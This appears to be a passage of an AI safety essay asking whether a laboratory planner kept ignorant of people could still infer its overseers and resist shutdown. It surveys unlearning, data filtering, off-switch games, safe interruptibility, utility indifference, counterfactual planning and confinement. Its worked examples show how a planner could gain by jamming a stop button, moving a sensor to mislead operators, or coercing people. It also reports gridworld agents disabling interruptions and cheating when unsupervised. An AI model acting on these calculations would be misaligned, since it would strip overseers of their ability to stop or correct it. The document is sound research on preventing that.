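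GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so newer models probably do better still. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a planner could infer its overseers under the ban. The models already knew about Paris, including its position and food, and only had to connect a new label to that concept. A planner that has never encountered people would have no concept of them to connect. A fairer test would remove every mention of Paris from the original training data and then ask what City 50337 is like.

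*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) builds on this work by studying how models use facts from earlier training data to explain examples they see later. Older work found that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, and the paper suggests this may be because they infer from later evidence which sources to trust. That is a small inference about whoever produced the training data, though a model can make it by rating sources without picturing an author.

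Removing a fact after training runs into a related problem. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can deduce the third. They define a fact k as deeply unlearned only if

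k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

Here K is everything the model knew, U is what the unlearning removed, R is a set of logical rules, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules.

Researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, taught these to four language models, and tried four unlearning methods on 55 of the relationships, one at a time. A method succeeded if it removed at least 80% of a smallest set of facts whose removal would block every way of deducing the relationship, and kept at least 80% of the other facts. No method did both. Forgetting one relationship could require removing more than ten supporting facts, and in the best case a model also lost 23% of the unrelated facts.

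Later researchers found the same weakness in other settings. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) takes a model that was supposed to forget a fact, extracts the connected facts, and has another language model try to infer the missing one from them. It concludes that a fact can disappear from a model's answers to direct questions and still be recoverable in this way. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes a remedy that searches for the chains of reasoning leading to the fact, checks which ones really support it, and cuts those at as few points as possible.

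Removing a belief along with its supporting facts works well when those facts are otherwise unimportant. The facts supporting the existence of an overseer would include when interruptions occur (after hazards), how their pattern changes with the equipment, and how pressure bursts a vessel. The planner needs most of these to plan its experiments. The facts supporting a belief such as "operators trust the gauge" may be few and of little use in chemistry, so developers could remove them with much less harm to the planner's work.

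### Filtering out a subject

Developers can also keep a subject out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They drew a list of suspicious terms from an existing collection of 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In a less strict version, used only in the last stage of training, they used a small language model to filter the suspicious documents instead of dropping them all.

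Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The filtered models performed close to chance when judging answers about the forbidden subject one at a time, and the filtering caused no measurable loss in other abilities.

The ignorance was also hard to reverse. Earlier safeguards, added after training, tend to fail within a few hundred steps of further training on the forbidden material. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still a modest amount, and that a determined attacker's main difficulty might be finding good material.

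But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge once it was supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract appeared next to the question, so they could still understand facts they hadn't learned. Methods that also scramble a model's internal processing of the subject reduced this effect, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both trained further and given the abstract.

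A planner at work is always in this open-book situation. Its log, its measurements and the objects around it serve as the supplied text, and filtering the training data doesn't remove them. The laboratory planner has a harder task than the models with the abstracts, which only had to find and understand a sentence. The planner has to infer the overseer because nothing in its log states the answer.

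Measuring ignorance was also difficult. The standard test offers four answers to each question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer without reading them. A test of what a planner knows about people would need similar care, since a planner might pass or fail for reasons unrelated to whether it models humans.

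The researchers also tried to make the filtered models more ignorant by training them on false biology. This had little benefit and often raised the models' scores on the forbidden subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Developers who give a planner false information about its overseers could have the same problem, because the planner can learn that it has overseers even from a false account of them.

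O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. It works much less well for general tendencies, such as writing insults, which a model can show without any exact knowledge. Knowledge about people includes both kinds. The wiring of the stop button and the habits of the night shift are precise facts that appear in few documents, and a filter could remove them. But nearly everything people write implies that they exist and want things, so a list of terms that caught this knowledge would leave hardly any human text to train on.

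### Filtering out the future

Language models with a cutoff date offer another way to measure leaks, because it is clear what information they should lack. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, all supposedly from before 1931. An earlier version nevertheless identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and could name some of his laws. The 13-billion version also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the texts for anachronisms, but some documents are misdated, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes.

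In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a smaller model, TypewriterLM, and tested it both for information it had retained and for information it should not have. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from 54 billion tokens of text, and restricted the answers in its later training to words from the historical sources plus a short list of function words. They then asked several models about 1,744 historical events.

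| Model | Cutoff | Recalled events before the cutoff | Recalled events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, trained to follow instructions | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, trained to follow instructions | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, trained to follow instructions | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

These figures count an answer as correct if it adds accurate information about the event, even if the year is wrong. If the year must also be right, talkie recalls 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the later ones, and TypewriterLM recalls 6.2% and 0.1%.

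The test can only detect leaked events that the model recalls, so the low figures for later events may understate the leakage. TypewriterLM recalls a fifth of the events that were allowed in its training data. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 3% of the later events must have leaked into that data, five times as many as the test detected. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall, or lower, if some correct answers were good guesses. A more capable model trained on the same data would probably recall more of the leaked events.

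Luo and colleagues found the cause of two of the leaks. The model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library catalogue dates some journals by their first issue. A journal founded before 1913 therefore passed the filter along with every volume it published later. Nobody had looked for that mistake. Luo and colleagues warn that other leaks, such as modern social values, would be harder to find with questions about events.

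A less direct test measures how surprising descriptions of events from different years are to a model. Talkie's surprise rises after its cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, as it should if the filter mostly worked. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model with a cutoff, stresses that such a rise means little without a control model, because later texts might be harder for any model to predict. Luo and colleagues used a modern Llama model as a control, and its surprise stayed flat.

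Both the filter and the test would be harder to build for a ban on human modelling than for a date cutoff. Every document has a date, even if the catalogue gets it wrong, and a question about 1964 has an obvious answer. But developers have no label for how much a document reveals about people, and no list of events that would show whether a planner has begun to understand its operators.

Models with a cutoff can also be used to test how well a model handles something its training never covered. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python programs and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and larger models solved more. All the correct programs were single lines or slight changes to an example. In one case, talkie wrote a program to decode a cipher by copying the encoding program and replacing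 a plus sign with a minus. A model with no knowledge of digital computers can do a little programming from examples, much as the filtered biology models could use an abstract.

Reconstructing a missing theory without examples would be much harder. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. That would be a fairer test of Yudkowsky's claim than a falling apple, because the model would have the measurements and mathematics that physicists had then. However, no later knowledge could be allowed to leak into the training data.

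Talkie has so far failed at a much easier inference about its own makers. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* (2026), Duvenaud said that, as far as the team can tell, the models are not yet smart enough to work out their own cutoff date by introspection. They have plenty of evidence, because the events they know about become scarce after 1930. A person who noticed this might ask who chose that year and why. Levine and colleagues plan much larger models of the same kind, and testing each of them in the same way would show how capable a model has to be before it can infer what its developers left out.

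## Why a planner that knows nothing of people might resist shutdown

A short calculation shows why a planner that knew as little about its makers as talkie does could still have a reason to avoid interruptions.

### The motive in numbers

Suppose the laboratory planner earns 10 points for each finished sample, and the quickest route to one includes a hazardous heating. Operators interrupt 16% of these heatings, and an interruption ruins the sample. The route is then worth

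0.84 × 10 + 0.16 × 0 = 8.4 points.

If the planner can prevent the interruption by giving up c points, for example in time or spare parts, the route is worth 10 − c. Prevention is therefore the better choice whenever c is less than 1.6. The planner only has to prefer 10 points to 8.4, and the calculation has no term for self-preservation or for people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mentions critics who thought that an AI would have no reason to resist unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, but this planner has a reason without such programming.

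Now add a slower route that has no hazardous steps and is worth 9 points. The planner prefers it to the hazardous route, so the motive first shows up as avoidance. Prevention is now worth at most 1 point, because 10 − c has to exceed 9. The planner chooses the slower route because operators don't interrupt its steps. Most operators would be pleased with that choice, but the steps they don't interrupt are not always safe. If they can't see inside one of the ovens, they will rarely interrupt anything in it, and the planner will have a reason to move its hazardous heatings there.

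The strength of the motive depends on how much value an interruption would remove. If finishing is worth V, an interrupted run is worth W, and the probability of interruption is p, then preventing it is worth up to p(V − W). If p is 0.16, preventing a pause that lowers the sample's score from 10 to 9.5 is worth only 0.08 points. A permanent shutdown removes far more value because it also ends all later work. If that work is worth 5,000 points, even a 0.1% chance of shutdown makes prevention worth 5 points, although the planner would have little evidence for estimating the probability of such a rare event.

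Whether a planner resists shutdown also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose that jamming the stop button loses 40 points in time but prevents every later interruption, saving 1.6 points per hazardous run. The planner recovers its loss after 25 runs, so one that looks only 20 runs ahead would leave the button alone. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes this as a safety advantage of short planning horizons, since such a planner never develops a capability that becomes worthwhile only beyond its horizon. The advantage disappears if jamming takes little time, because the planner would recover a 1-point loss within a single run.

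Knowing about people can even weaken a planner's motive to resist shutdown. Suppose jamming the button lowers the score by only 0.1 points. A planner that attributes its interruptions to a relay values jamming at 9.9. A planner that expects operators to notice the jammed button and cut the power 30% of the time values jamming at 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 = 6.9, which is less than the 8.4 it gets by leaving the button alone. The ban could therefore lead to more attempts at resistance, though they would be clumsy and operators would often catch them.

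### What a human model adds

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses actions that have a downside for an agent but make its programmers less likely to press a shutdown button. Examples include deceiving the programmers and physically blocking the button. The motive is the same for both, but deceiving people skilfully requires a model of humans.

A planner with a good model of its operators could persuade them, for instance by tailoring a risk assessment to what they find convincing. It could deceive them by hiding a problem from the one person who would recognise it. And if it foresaw that a jammed button would lead someone to cut the power, it could secure the power supply first.

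A planner can manipulate its operators without a model of humans. If its records show that interruptions follow high gauge readings, it can predict that moving the sensor to a cooler part of the vessel will make interruptions rarer. Moving the sensor would lead the operators to believe the vessel is cooler than it is, even though the planner has no concept of belief.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control to brake. Bob's car follows, earning reward for reaching its destination quickly and losing some for driving too close. When Bob's car is very close, Adam does not brake because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the time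 it saves is worth more than the penalty. To learn this, it only has to detect that slowdowns are rarer at short distances. As a result, Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road.

The car could learn the trick only because it had already driven too close and observed the result. A model of humans would let a planner predict how people will react in new situations. Without one, a planner is mostly limited to manipulation it has come across by accident.

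### Deference in the off-switch game

A model of humans can also give a planner a reason to accept interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is unknown. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

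Suppose the laboratory planner has the same goal and is considering a heating step. It assigns an 84% chance that the heating is worth 10 points to the operators and a 16% chance that it harms them, which is worth −20 points. Acting at once has an expected value of 8.4 − 3.2 = 5.2 points. If the operators can tell the two cases apart and stop only the harmful heating, waiting has an expected value of 8.4 points, because the harm never happens.

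A planner that treats interruptions as random reaches the opposite conclusion. It expects 16% of heatings to stop regardless of their value, so waiting is worth only 0.84 × 5.2, or about 4.4.

| Option | Interruptions reflect the operators' judgement | Interruptions are random |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Announce and wait | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Operators interrupt 16% of heatings in both columns. The planner defers in the first column because it treats an interruption as evidence that the heating was harmful. If instead an action goes ahead with probability p regardless of its value, waiting is worth p × E[U], where E[U] is the action's expected value. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, the value of not acting, so the planner never gains by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a planner overseen by a perfectly rational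 human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

A ban on human models therefore removes a reason for the planner to defer as well as its means to deceive. The planner can still learn, without a human model, that interruptions tend to prevent bad outcomes. If it loses 20 points for a burst vessel, and the heatings that get interrupted are the ones about to burst a vessel, it should value whatever interrupts it much as it would value a relief valve. But this works only for harms that lower the planner's own score. Operators would also stop a heating that was about to fill the room with toxic fumes, and a planner that earns points only for conductivity would count that interruption as a pure loss.

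Even a planner that models humans has reason to defer to them only if they are reliable enough. Suppose the operators in the example are as likely to stop a good heating as to allow a harmful one. The planner should wait for them only if they are wrong less than 28% of the time. If it becomes 98% sure that the heating is good, it should wait only if they are wrong less than 4% of the time. If it is certain, any chance that they are wrong is a reason to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that not deferring is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

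*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. Developers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful actions.

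The game also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it has other sources of information, it may do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues make a related objection. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The system could be very uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and study the question carefully, but still resist when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people. This is because it is not uncertain about the goal itself, which is the mistake the programmers want to correct.

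The ban removes a safeguard that works only under fairly demanding conditions. It removes almost nothing when the planner's goal is a conductivity reading, because that planner has no uncertainty about human values that an interruption could resolve.

### More resources, more knowledge

A planner can also acquire a reason to learn about people even if developers have kept people out of its data. Rohin Shah made this argument to Garrabrant in 2021. Shah mostly accepted that a science and engineering system somewhat smarter than people would be safe without human models, because it could not successfully turn on people without understanding them. But for a vastly more intelligent system, Shah found the approach more frightening than training on human feedback.

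If a planner that knows nothing of people has goals, it will probably want more resources to achieve them. Getting those resources would give it a reason to study the outside world, which contains people. It could then learn about people very quickly and act against them before anyone noticed that it knew about them.

Garrabrant, who by then valued the ban mainly because it could make systems easier to monitor, replied that nobody should rely on such systems forever. A limited system might develop technology, such as brain scanning, that makes a safer approach possible. Developers would have to bring in human values later. Shah agreed that nobody needs the most intelligent system possible and was willing to postpone the problem in this way, though he was not entirely comfortable doing so.

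Shah's argument drops the assumption that a planner can learn only from its log. The log contains very little information, but a planner with access to a camera could collect far more within a second, and it would have a reason to look for one. Suppose the laboratory planner expects to complete 1,000 runs worth 8.4 points each, and 10% more electricity would allow 100 more. Those runs would add 840 points, enough to justify considerable effort to find out what limits the supply. If a person sets the limit, the planner will come across that person's decisions.

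The argument is weaker for a planner with a bounded task. If it has to test forty compounds and then stop, extra electricity soon becomes useless. The argument also assumes that the planner has a channel to the outside world or can create one. Garrabrant's reply works only if developers stop increasing the planner's abilities in time. Neither Garrabrant nor Shah claimed to know how capable a system must be before the danger begins.

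### Two tests in small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested whether simple learning agents develop motives to resist shutdown from reward alone. Its worlds were grids of at most ten by ten cells, with no people to model. Two agents, A2C and Rainbow, trained for a million steps in each world. The training was repeated 20 times, and the worst quarter of the runs was discarded.

In the off-switch world, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step. The direct path led through a cell that had a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ended after 100 steps. A detour led over a button that disabled this interruption. Suppose the direct path takes ten steps and the detour adds four. The direct path then earns either 40 or −100 points, an average of −30, while the detour always earns 36. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the button even though the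 detour scored higher.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that A2C learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, which uses a form of Q-learning, learned to ignore it, but only after a small change to its code. With the change, when an interruption overrode Rainbow's move, it learned from the move that actually took place instead of the one it had chosen.

In the absent-supervisor world, the agent could take a shortcut to the goal, but it lost 30 points for doing so if a supervisor was present. The supervisor was present in half of the episodes, and the agent could always see whether it was there. The designers wanted the agent to take the long way every time. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

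The agents needed only a rule that taking the shortcut loses 30 points when a certain signal is on, though we would call the same behaviour sneaky in a person. The test gave them that signal, whereas the laboratory planner would have to find one, such as the hours when interruptions are rare. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests random inspections as a remedy. If the shortcut saves six steps and the agent can't predict inspections, taking it lowers the agent's expected score once more than 20% of episodes are inspected.

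These results date from 2017, and both agents learned by trial and error. A2C had to experience many interruptions before it learned that the button was worth a detour. A planner with an accurate world model could work out the button's value without pressing it. The language models that have since interfered with shutdown in tests are weaker evidence here, because they learned from human writing.

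### Learning as if nobody would interrupt

Developers might accept that a planner will learn about interruptions and instead try to remove its motive for resisting them. The simplest method is to subtract points for tampering. With a penalty of 2 points, jamming the button to save 1.6 would lower the planner's score, but the planner would still gain by preventing interruptions in a way the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to offset the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They want a system with no reason to search for such loopholes.

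Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, defines the shutdown problem by three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause this press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The third requirement makes the problem hard, since a planner that does nothing meets the other two.

Orseau and Armstrong's method keeps interruptions from affecting what an agent learns about its task. In their opening example, a warehouse robot earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half of the time it rains, and an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the expected reward for fetching a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers want it to go out. Deleting the interrupted trips from its data would probably introduce another bias.

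Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff, as if it had chosen to do so. The learning rule must not attribute what happens under the substitute policy to the agent's earlier decisions.

Q-learning does this, but a similar method called Sarsa does not. Both store a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the stored value towards a new estimate, based on the reward r and the next state s′:

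- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′).

Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually followed. Suppose the next state is a loaded vessel, which the planner can heat for 10 points or leave alone for none, and the discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. Interruptions force the planner to leave the vessel alone 16% of the time. Q-learning uses the 10 every time, so it values loading the vessel at 10. Sarsa uses 10 in 84% of runs and 0 in the rest, so its estimate settles at 8.4, and the planner again has a motive to resist interruption.

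A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When an interruption imposes an action, the modified version draws another action from the agent's own policy and learns from that instead. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker guarantee for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great intelligence does not by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

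The method lowers the planner's average score. A planner that values the hazardous route at 10 will choose it over the safe route worth 9, but will earn only 8.4 on average because operators still interrupt it. It loses 0.6 points per sample in return for having no motive to resist. This conflicts with the requirement that a competent planner take interruption rates into account, especially when interruptions follow a schedule. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that operators stop at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should prepare for the interruption, but if it acts as if interruptions never happen, it could start a long synthesis at 1:30.

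The guarantee also covers only interruptions that replace the agent's actions. If operators instead cut the power to the furnace, the planner may choose to heat the vessel and find that it stays cold. Q-learning would then lower the value it assigns to heating, as it would after any equipment failure. Rainbow's code needed changing for much the same reason.

The proof also requires the agent to keep exploring, so the button cannot work every time during training. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, a press still has a 7% chance of being ignored after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that practical systems could use faster ones. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method, including those that adjust a policy directly, can be made safe.

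Interruptions can cause another problem when several agents learn in the same environment. Even if Adam's and Bob's self-driving cars each use a learning method that is safe for a single agent, Bob's car could learn to follow too closely, because Adam changes the surroundings Bob's car learns from when he interrupts his own car. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that agents which learn only about their own actions can avoid this if they detect interruptions and discard the affected data. A laboratory with several planners might therefore have to tell each one when operators had interrupted another, but a strict ban on data about people would withhold that information.

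### Compensation for a shutdown

Utility indifference removes the motive to resist shutdown by making an interruption worth as much to the agent as carrying on. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) uses the example of an AI that humans can destroy with explosives if it turns against them. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person with a finger on it, but it would have no reason to if it did not care whether the explosives went off.

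The laboratory planner has no incentive to prevent or cause an interruption only if the compensation for an interrupted run is exactly 10 points. If it gets 4 points, the hazardous route is worth 9.04, and the planner would give up as much as 0.96 points to prevent an interruption. If it gets 13 points, the route is worth 10.48, and the planner would give up as much as 2.52 points to make sure that operators interrupt it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

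No fixed payment works for long, because the planner's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate it for each action a. They use one utility function for normal operation, U(normal), and another that rewards shutting down properly, U(shutdown). If someone presses the button, the agent receives U(shutdown) plus the correction

f(a) = E[U(normal) | no press, a] − E[U(shutdown) | press, a].

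The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button. It still shuts down after a press, because the correction is fixed by then and shutting down gives it the most utility. Before a press, it won't give up any utility to change the probability of one.

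The corrected agent also won't spend any effort to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to the shutdown button would take slightly more effort. The agent will skip that effort because the correction offsets any penalty in U(shutdown) for machines that keep running. A laboratory planner that programmed its own robot arms could likewise leave out the stop function without meaning to resist anyone.

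Another failure arises because the expected value without a press depends on when presses happen. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. If it first builds an arm that presses its shutdown button after tails, every toss without a press is heads, so the formula gives it an expected 10 points and the agent gains by arranging its own shutdown.

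A planner with no model of humans could exploit the same flaw through its table of interruption rates. Suppose half of its samples are worth 10 points and half are worthless. It could start a hazardous heating after every worthless sample, because operators interrupt 16% of such heatings. Among the runs without an interruption, the share of good samples would rise from 50% to 54%, and the planner's expected score would rise from 5 to 5.4 points. Unless the heatings lowered the score by more than 0.4 points on average, the planner would have a reason to create hazards under a design meant to make shutdown safe.

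*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains that an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever some event happens behaves as if the event were impossible, provided that its actions can't change the event's probability. This condition fails for shutdown, because an indifferent planner can change the probability of being shut down, even though it has no direct reason to. The methods also assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. The compensation an agent receives when it switches goals is unstable too, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. Adding a small bonus might help protect the compensation.

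### Planning with a button that does nothing

Holtman's counterfactual planning keeps the planner's reward the same but changes the model it plans with. The system learns about the real world as usual. It then builds a second, deliberately inaccurate model in which pressing the stop button has no effect, finds the best action in that model, and takes that action in the real world. If someone has pressed the real button, the system does nothing instead.

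In the laboratory, the second model predicts that heating will continue after the button is pressed. Under this model, the hazardous route is worth 10 points whatever happens to the button, so jamming it only loses points. As with Q-learning, the planner chooses the hazardous route over the safe one and loses 0.6 points per sample.

Holtman adds two automatic stops that the planning model also leaves out. One is a time limit, in case the overseers can no longer act. The other stops the system if its expected score rises above a set limit, which could indicate a sudden growth in power. A score limit could help enforce Garrabrant's condition that the system should not scale without bound, if developers knew where to set it.

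The same method can protect corrections to the planner's goal. Suppose developers can type a new reward function into a terminal, and the current one gives a point per paperclip. An ordinary planner could make 10 paperclips now, or type in a function that gives it an astronomically large reward for doing nothing. It would fight for control of the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's version scores all future actions by the current function, so it gains nothing by changing which function the terminal sends later.

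Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice that the stop button hinders its goal, because it confuses the real system with the agent in its planning model. The goal belongs to that agent, and the button hinders nothing in the model. The real system only copies the agent's actions. This argument is convincing for a system that works exactly as designed, but it doesn't cover a stop that acts outside the system, such as a power cut at the furnace, because the system can learn about that as an ordinary fact about its equipment.

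The planner may also seek control of the button to make people easier to coerce. Holtman describes a system that could make more paperclips by threatening people until they help. In its planning model, the button has no effect on the system, but the modelled people may not know that and may be harder to intimidate while they can reach it. The system would then block access to the button before making its threats. Counterfactual planning removes the direct motive to interfere with the button, and a ban on human modelling removes the means to plan this kind of coercion, which requires an accurate model of how people respond to threats.

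The ban does not stop the planner from damaging its stop mechanism for reasons unrelated to people. Holtman's planner is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could turn the terminal's metal into paperclips or use its parts for repairs. The laboratory planner might take a power supply from the stop circuit to keep a furnace running. Holtman proposes keeping such equipment far from where the planner works and giving the planner a steady supply of easier-to-get parts nearby. Errors in the learned model and random exploration could also damage the mechanism. Holtman does not think any technique can reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several independent safeguards because they are unlikely to all fail at once.

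## Restricting the domain and what reaches the planner

With counterfactual planning and similar methods, developers accept that a planner will learn about its interruptions. They could instead choose its tasks and data so that little evidence of overseers reaches it. This is easy for a program that plays Go against itself and much harder for a laboratory planner, which works with equipment that people built and can switch off.

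### A standard from computer security

The strictest form of this restriction has an exact definition, non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It holds when no action by one group of users affects what another group sees. SRI, the California research institute where they worked, credits the idea with giving a formal basis to military rules for separating levels of classified information.

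To apply it to the laboratory, take any sequence of commands w, from anyone, and let w₋ be the same sequence without the overseers' commands. The overseers do not interfere with the planner if, for every w,

out(w) = out(w₋),

where out is what the planner observes afterwards.

A working stop button breaks this condition. If an operator presses it during a heating, the temperature stops rising, and the planner's gauge shows the difference. But Goguen and Meseguer's definition can also cover a chosen set of commands, so developers could require non-interference for everything the overseers do except pressing the button. If the commands that create and edit the staff rota do not interfere with the planner, a planner that looks for a rota will never find one, even if the staff have written one.

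Even complete non-interference would leave some evidence of people. The definition compares what the planner sees with and without the overseers' commands, so it misses facts that were fixed before the system started, such as the height of the glove ports. Goguen and Meseguer also say that their approach does not address inference, where someone works out forbidden information from permitted information. The objection to the ban is mostly about such inferences, since the planner is allowed to see its gauges.

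### Games and proofs

Non-interference is achievable in a closed formal world such as Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from its rules and self-play. Overseers can halt such a program between two moves and restart it a week later with the same position on the board. If the program has no clock and no records from outside the game, it cannot learn that the pause happened. The objection's first claim, that the planner learns of its interruptions, is therefore false here, and the other claims depend on it.

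Some information still reaches the planner. A program that loses whenever it thinks for too long will learn that there is a time limit, and one that trains on human games will learn how people play. But a program can infer very little from a time limit about who set it, and developers can leave out the human games.

Theorem proving is nearly as closed and far more useful. A proof checker scores each attempt, so nobody has to approve the result. Information about people gets in mainly through the choice of theorems, and *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that more gets in when a puzzle encodes a human problem. A question about fitting twelve eight-hour shifts into a week reveals much more about people than a question about prime numbers. In practice, developers want the theorems that interest people. AlphaProof, a theorem prover that Google DeepMind described in detail in 2025, trained on formal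 problems that a language model had translated from about a million problems written by people.

### Generated worlds and confined oracles

A simulated world can contain objects, forces and obstacles but no people. If a program generates the world from random numbers, the planner can learn to navigate and build there without human text or video. Overseers can also pause the simulation between ticks without leaving a gap for the planner to notice.

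The philosopher David Chalmers examined this approach in 2010. He suggested that developers first create advanced AI in virtual worlds, where they could study it before giving it access to ours. He concluded that an ideal, "leakproof" version was impossible, or at least pointless, because even watching the AI lets information out, and an AI that has no effect on us is no use to us. A leakproof world would also have to keep out information about people, since an AI that understood human psychology could find a way to make its observers release it.

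Chalmers thought that some information would still get in, because people design the simulated world. He advised developers to minimise quirks of design and any hint that the world has a designer. For instance, a world exactly 4,096 cells wide would suggest a binary computer. He also considered running the AI's own computations outside the simulated physics, which would make them harder for the AI to tamper with. But this creates another clue, because an AI that examined its simulated body would find nothing in it that produced its decisions.

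These clues point to a designer without revealing much about the designer's beliefs. Chalmers expected confinement to fail against a system far more intelligent than people, but thought it worthwhile for early systems. The main drawback of confinement is that what a planner learns about an invented world is useful only where that world resembles ours. For example, a simulation accurate enough for discovering new battery materials would need to include most of the chemistry that the planner is supposed to find out.

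An oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, can work on real problems without touching the equipment. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied ways to control oracles in 2012 and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The questions are a serious problem for a ban on human modelling, because they give the oracle information about what people want to know. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a question of 800 letters can hold as much information as the outcomes of all 10,000 steps in the laboratory's log. Developers could accept only formal questions, but the oracle would then be close to a theorem prover.

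### Physical science with filtered data

A planner that runs real experiments can discover things that nobody put into a simulation. The experiments on filtered training data suggest that filtering can keep staff rotas and e-mails from the planner, but it can still observe the equipment and the interruptions.

Measurements of nature can also contain traces of people. Microsoft's Aurora, a 2025 system trained on more than a million hours of weather and other geophysical data, forecasts air pollution as well as storms. Nitrogen dioxide over many cities falls at weekends, when there is less traffic, so a planner with such data could find a seven-day cycle that no natural process explains. Removing the cycle would make the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

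| Domain | What still leaks | Useful work that remains | Where the objection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, learned by self-play | The rules and any time limit | Almost none outside the game | The planner does not learn of pauses |
| Theorem proving | Which theorems people choose | Mathematics and checking software against a specification | The planner does not learn of pauses |
| Generated worlds | Quirks of design | Practice for robots and general planning skills | The planner does not learn of pauses, and learns little about people |
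| Physical science with filtered data | Interruptions, artefacts, choice of tasks | New materials, drugs and forecasts | The planner learns little about what its overseers believe |

The protection in the last row is weaker than in the others because it depends on the planner being unable to infer much from the evidence it does receive.

### How much an interruption reveals

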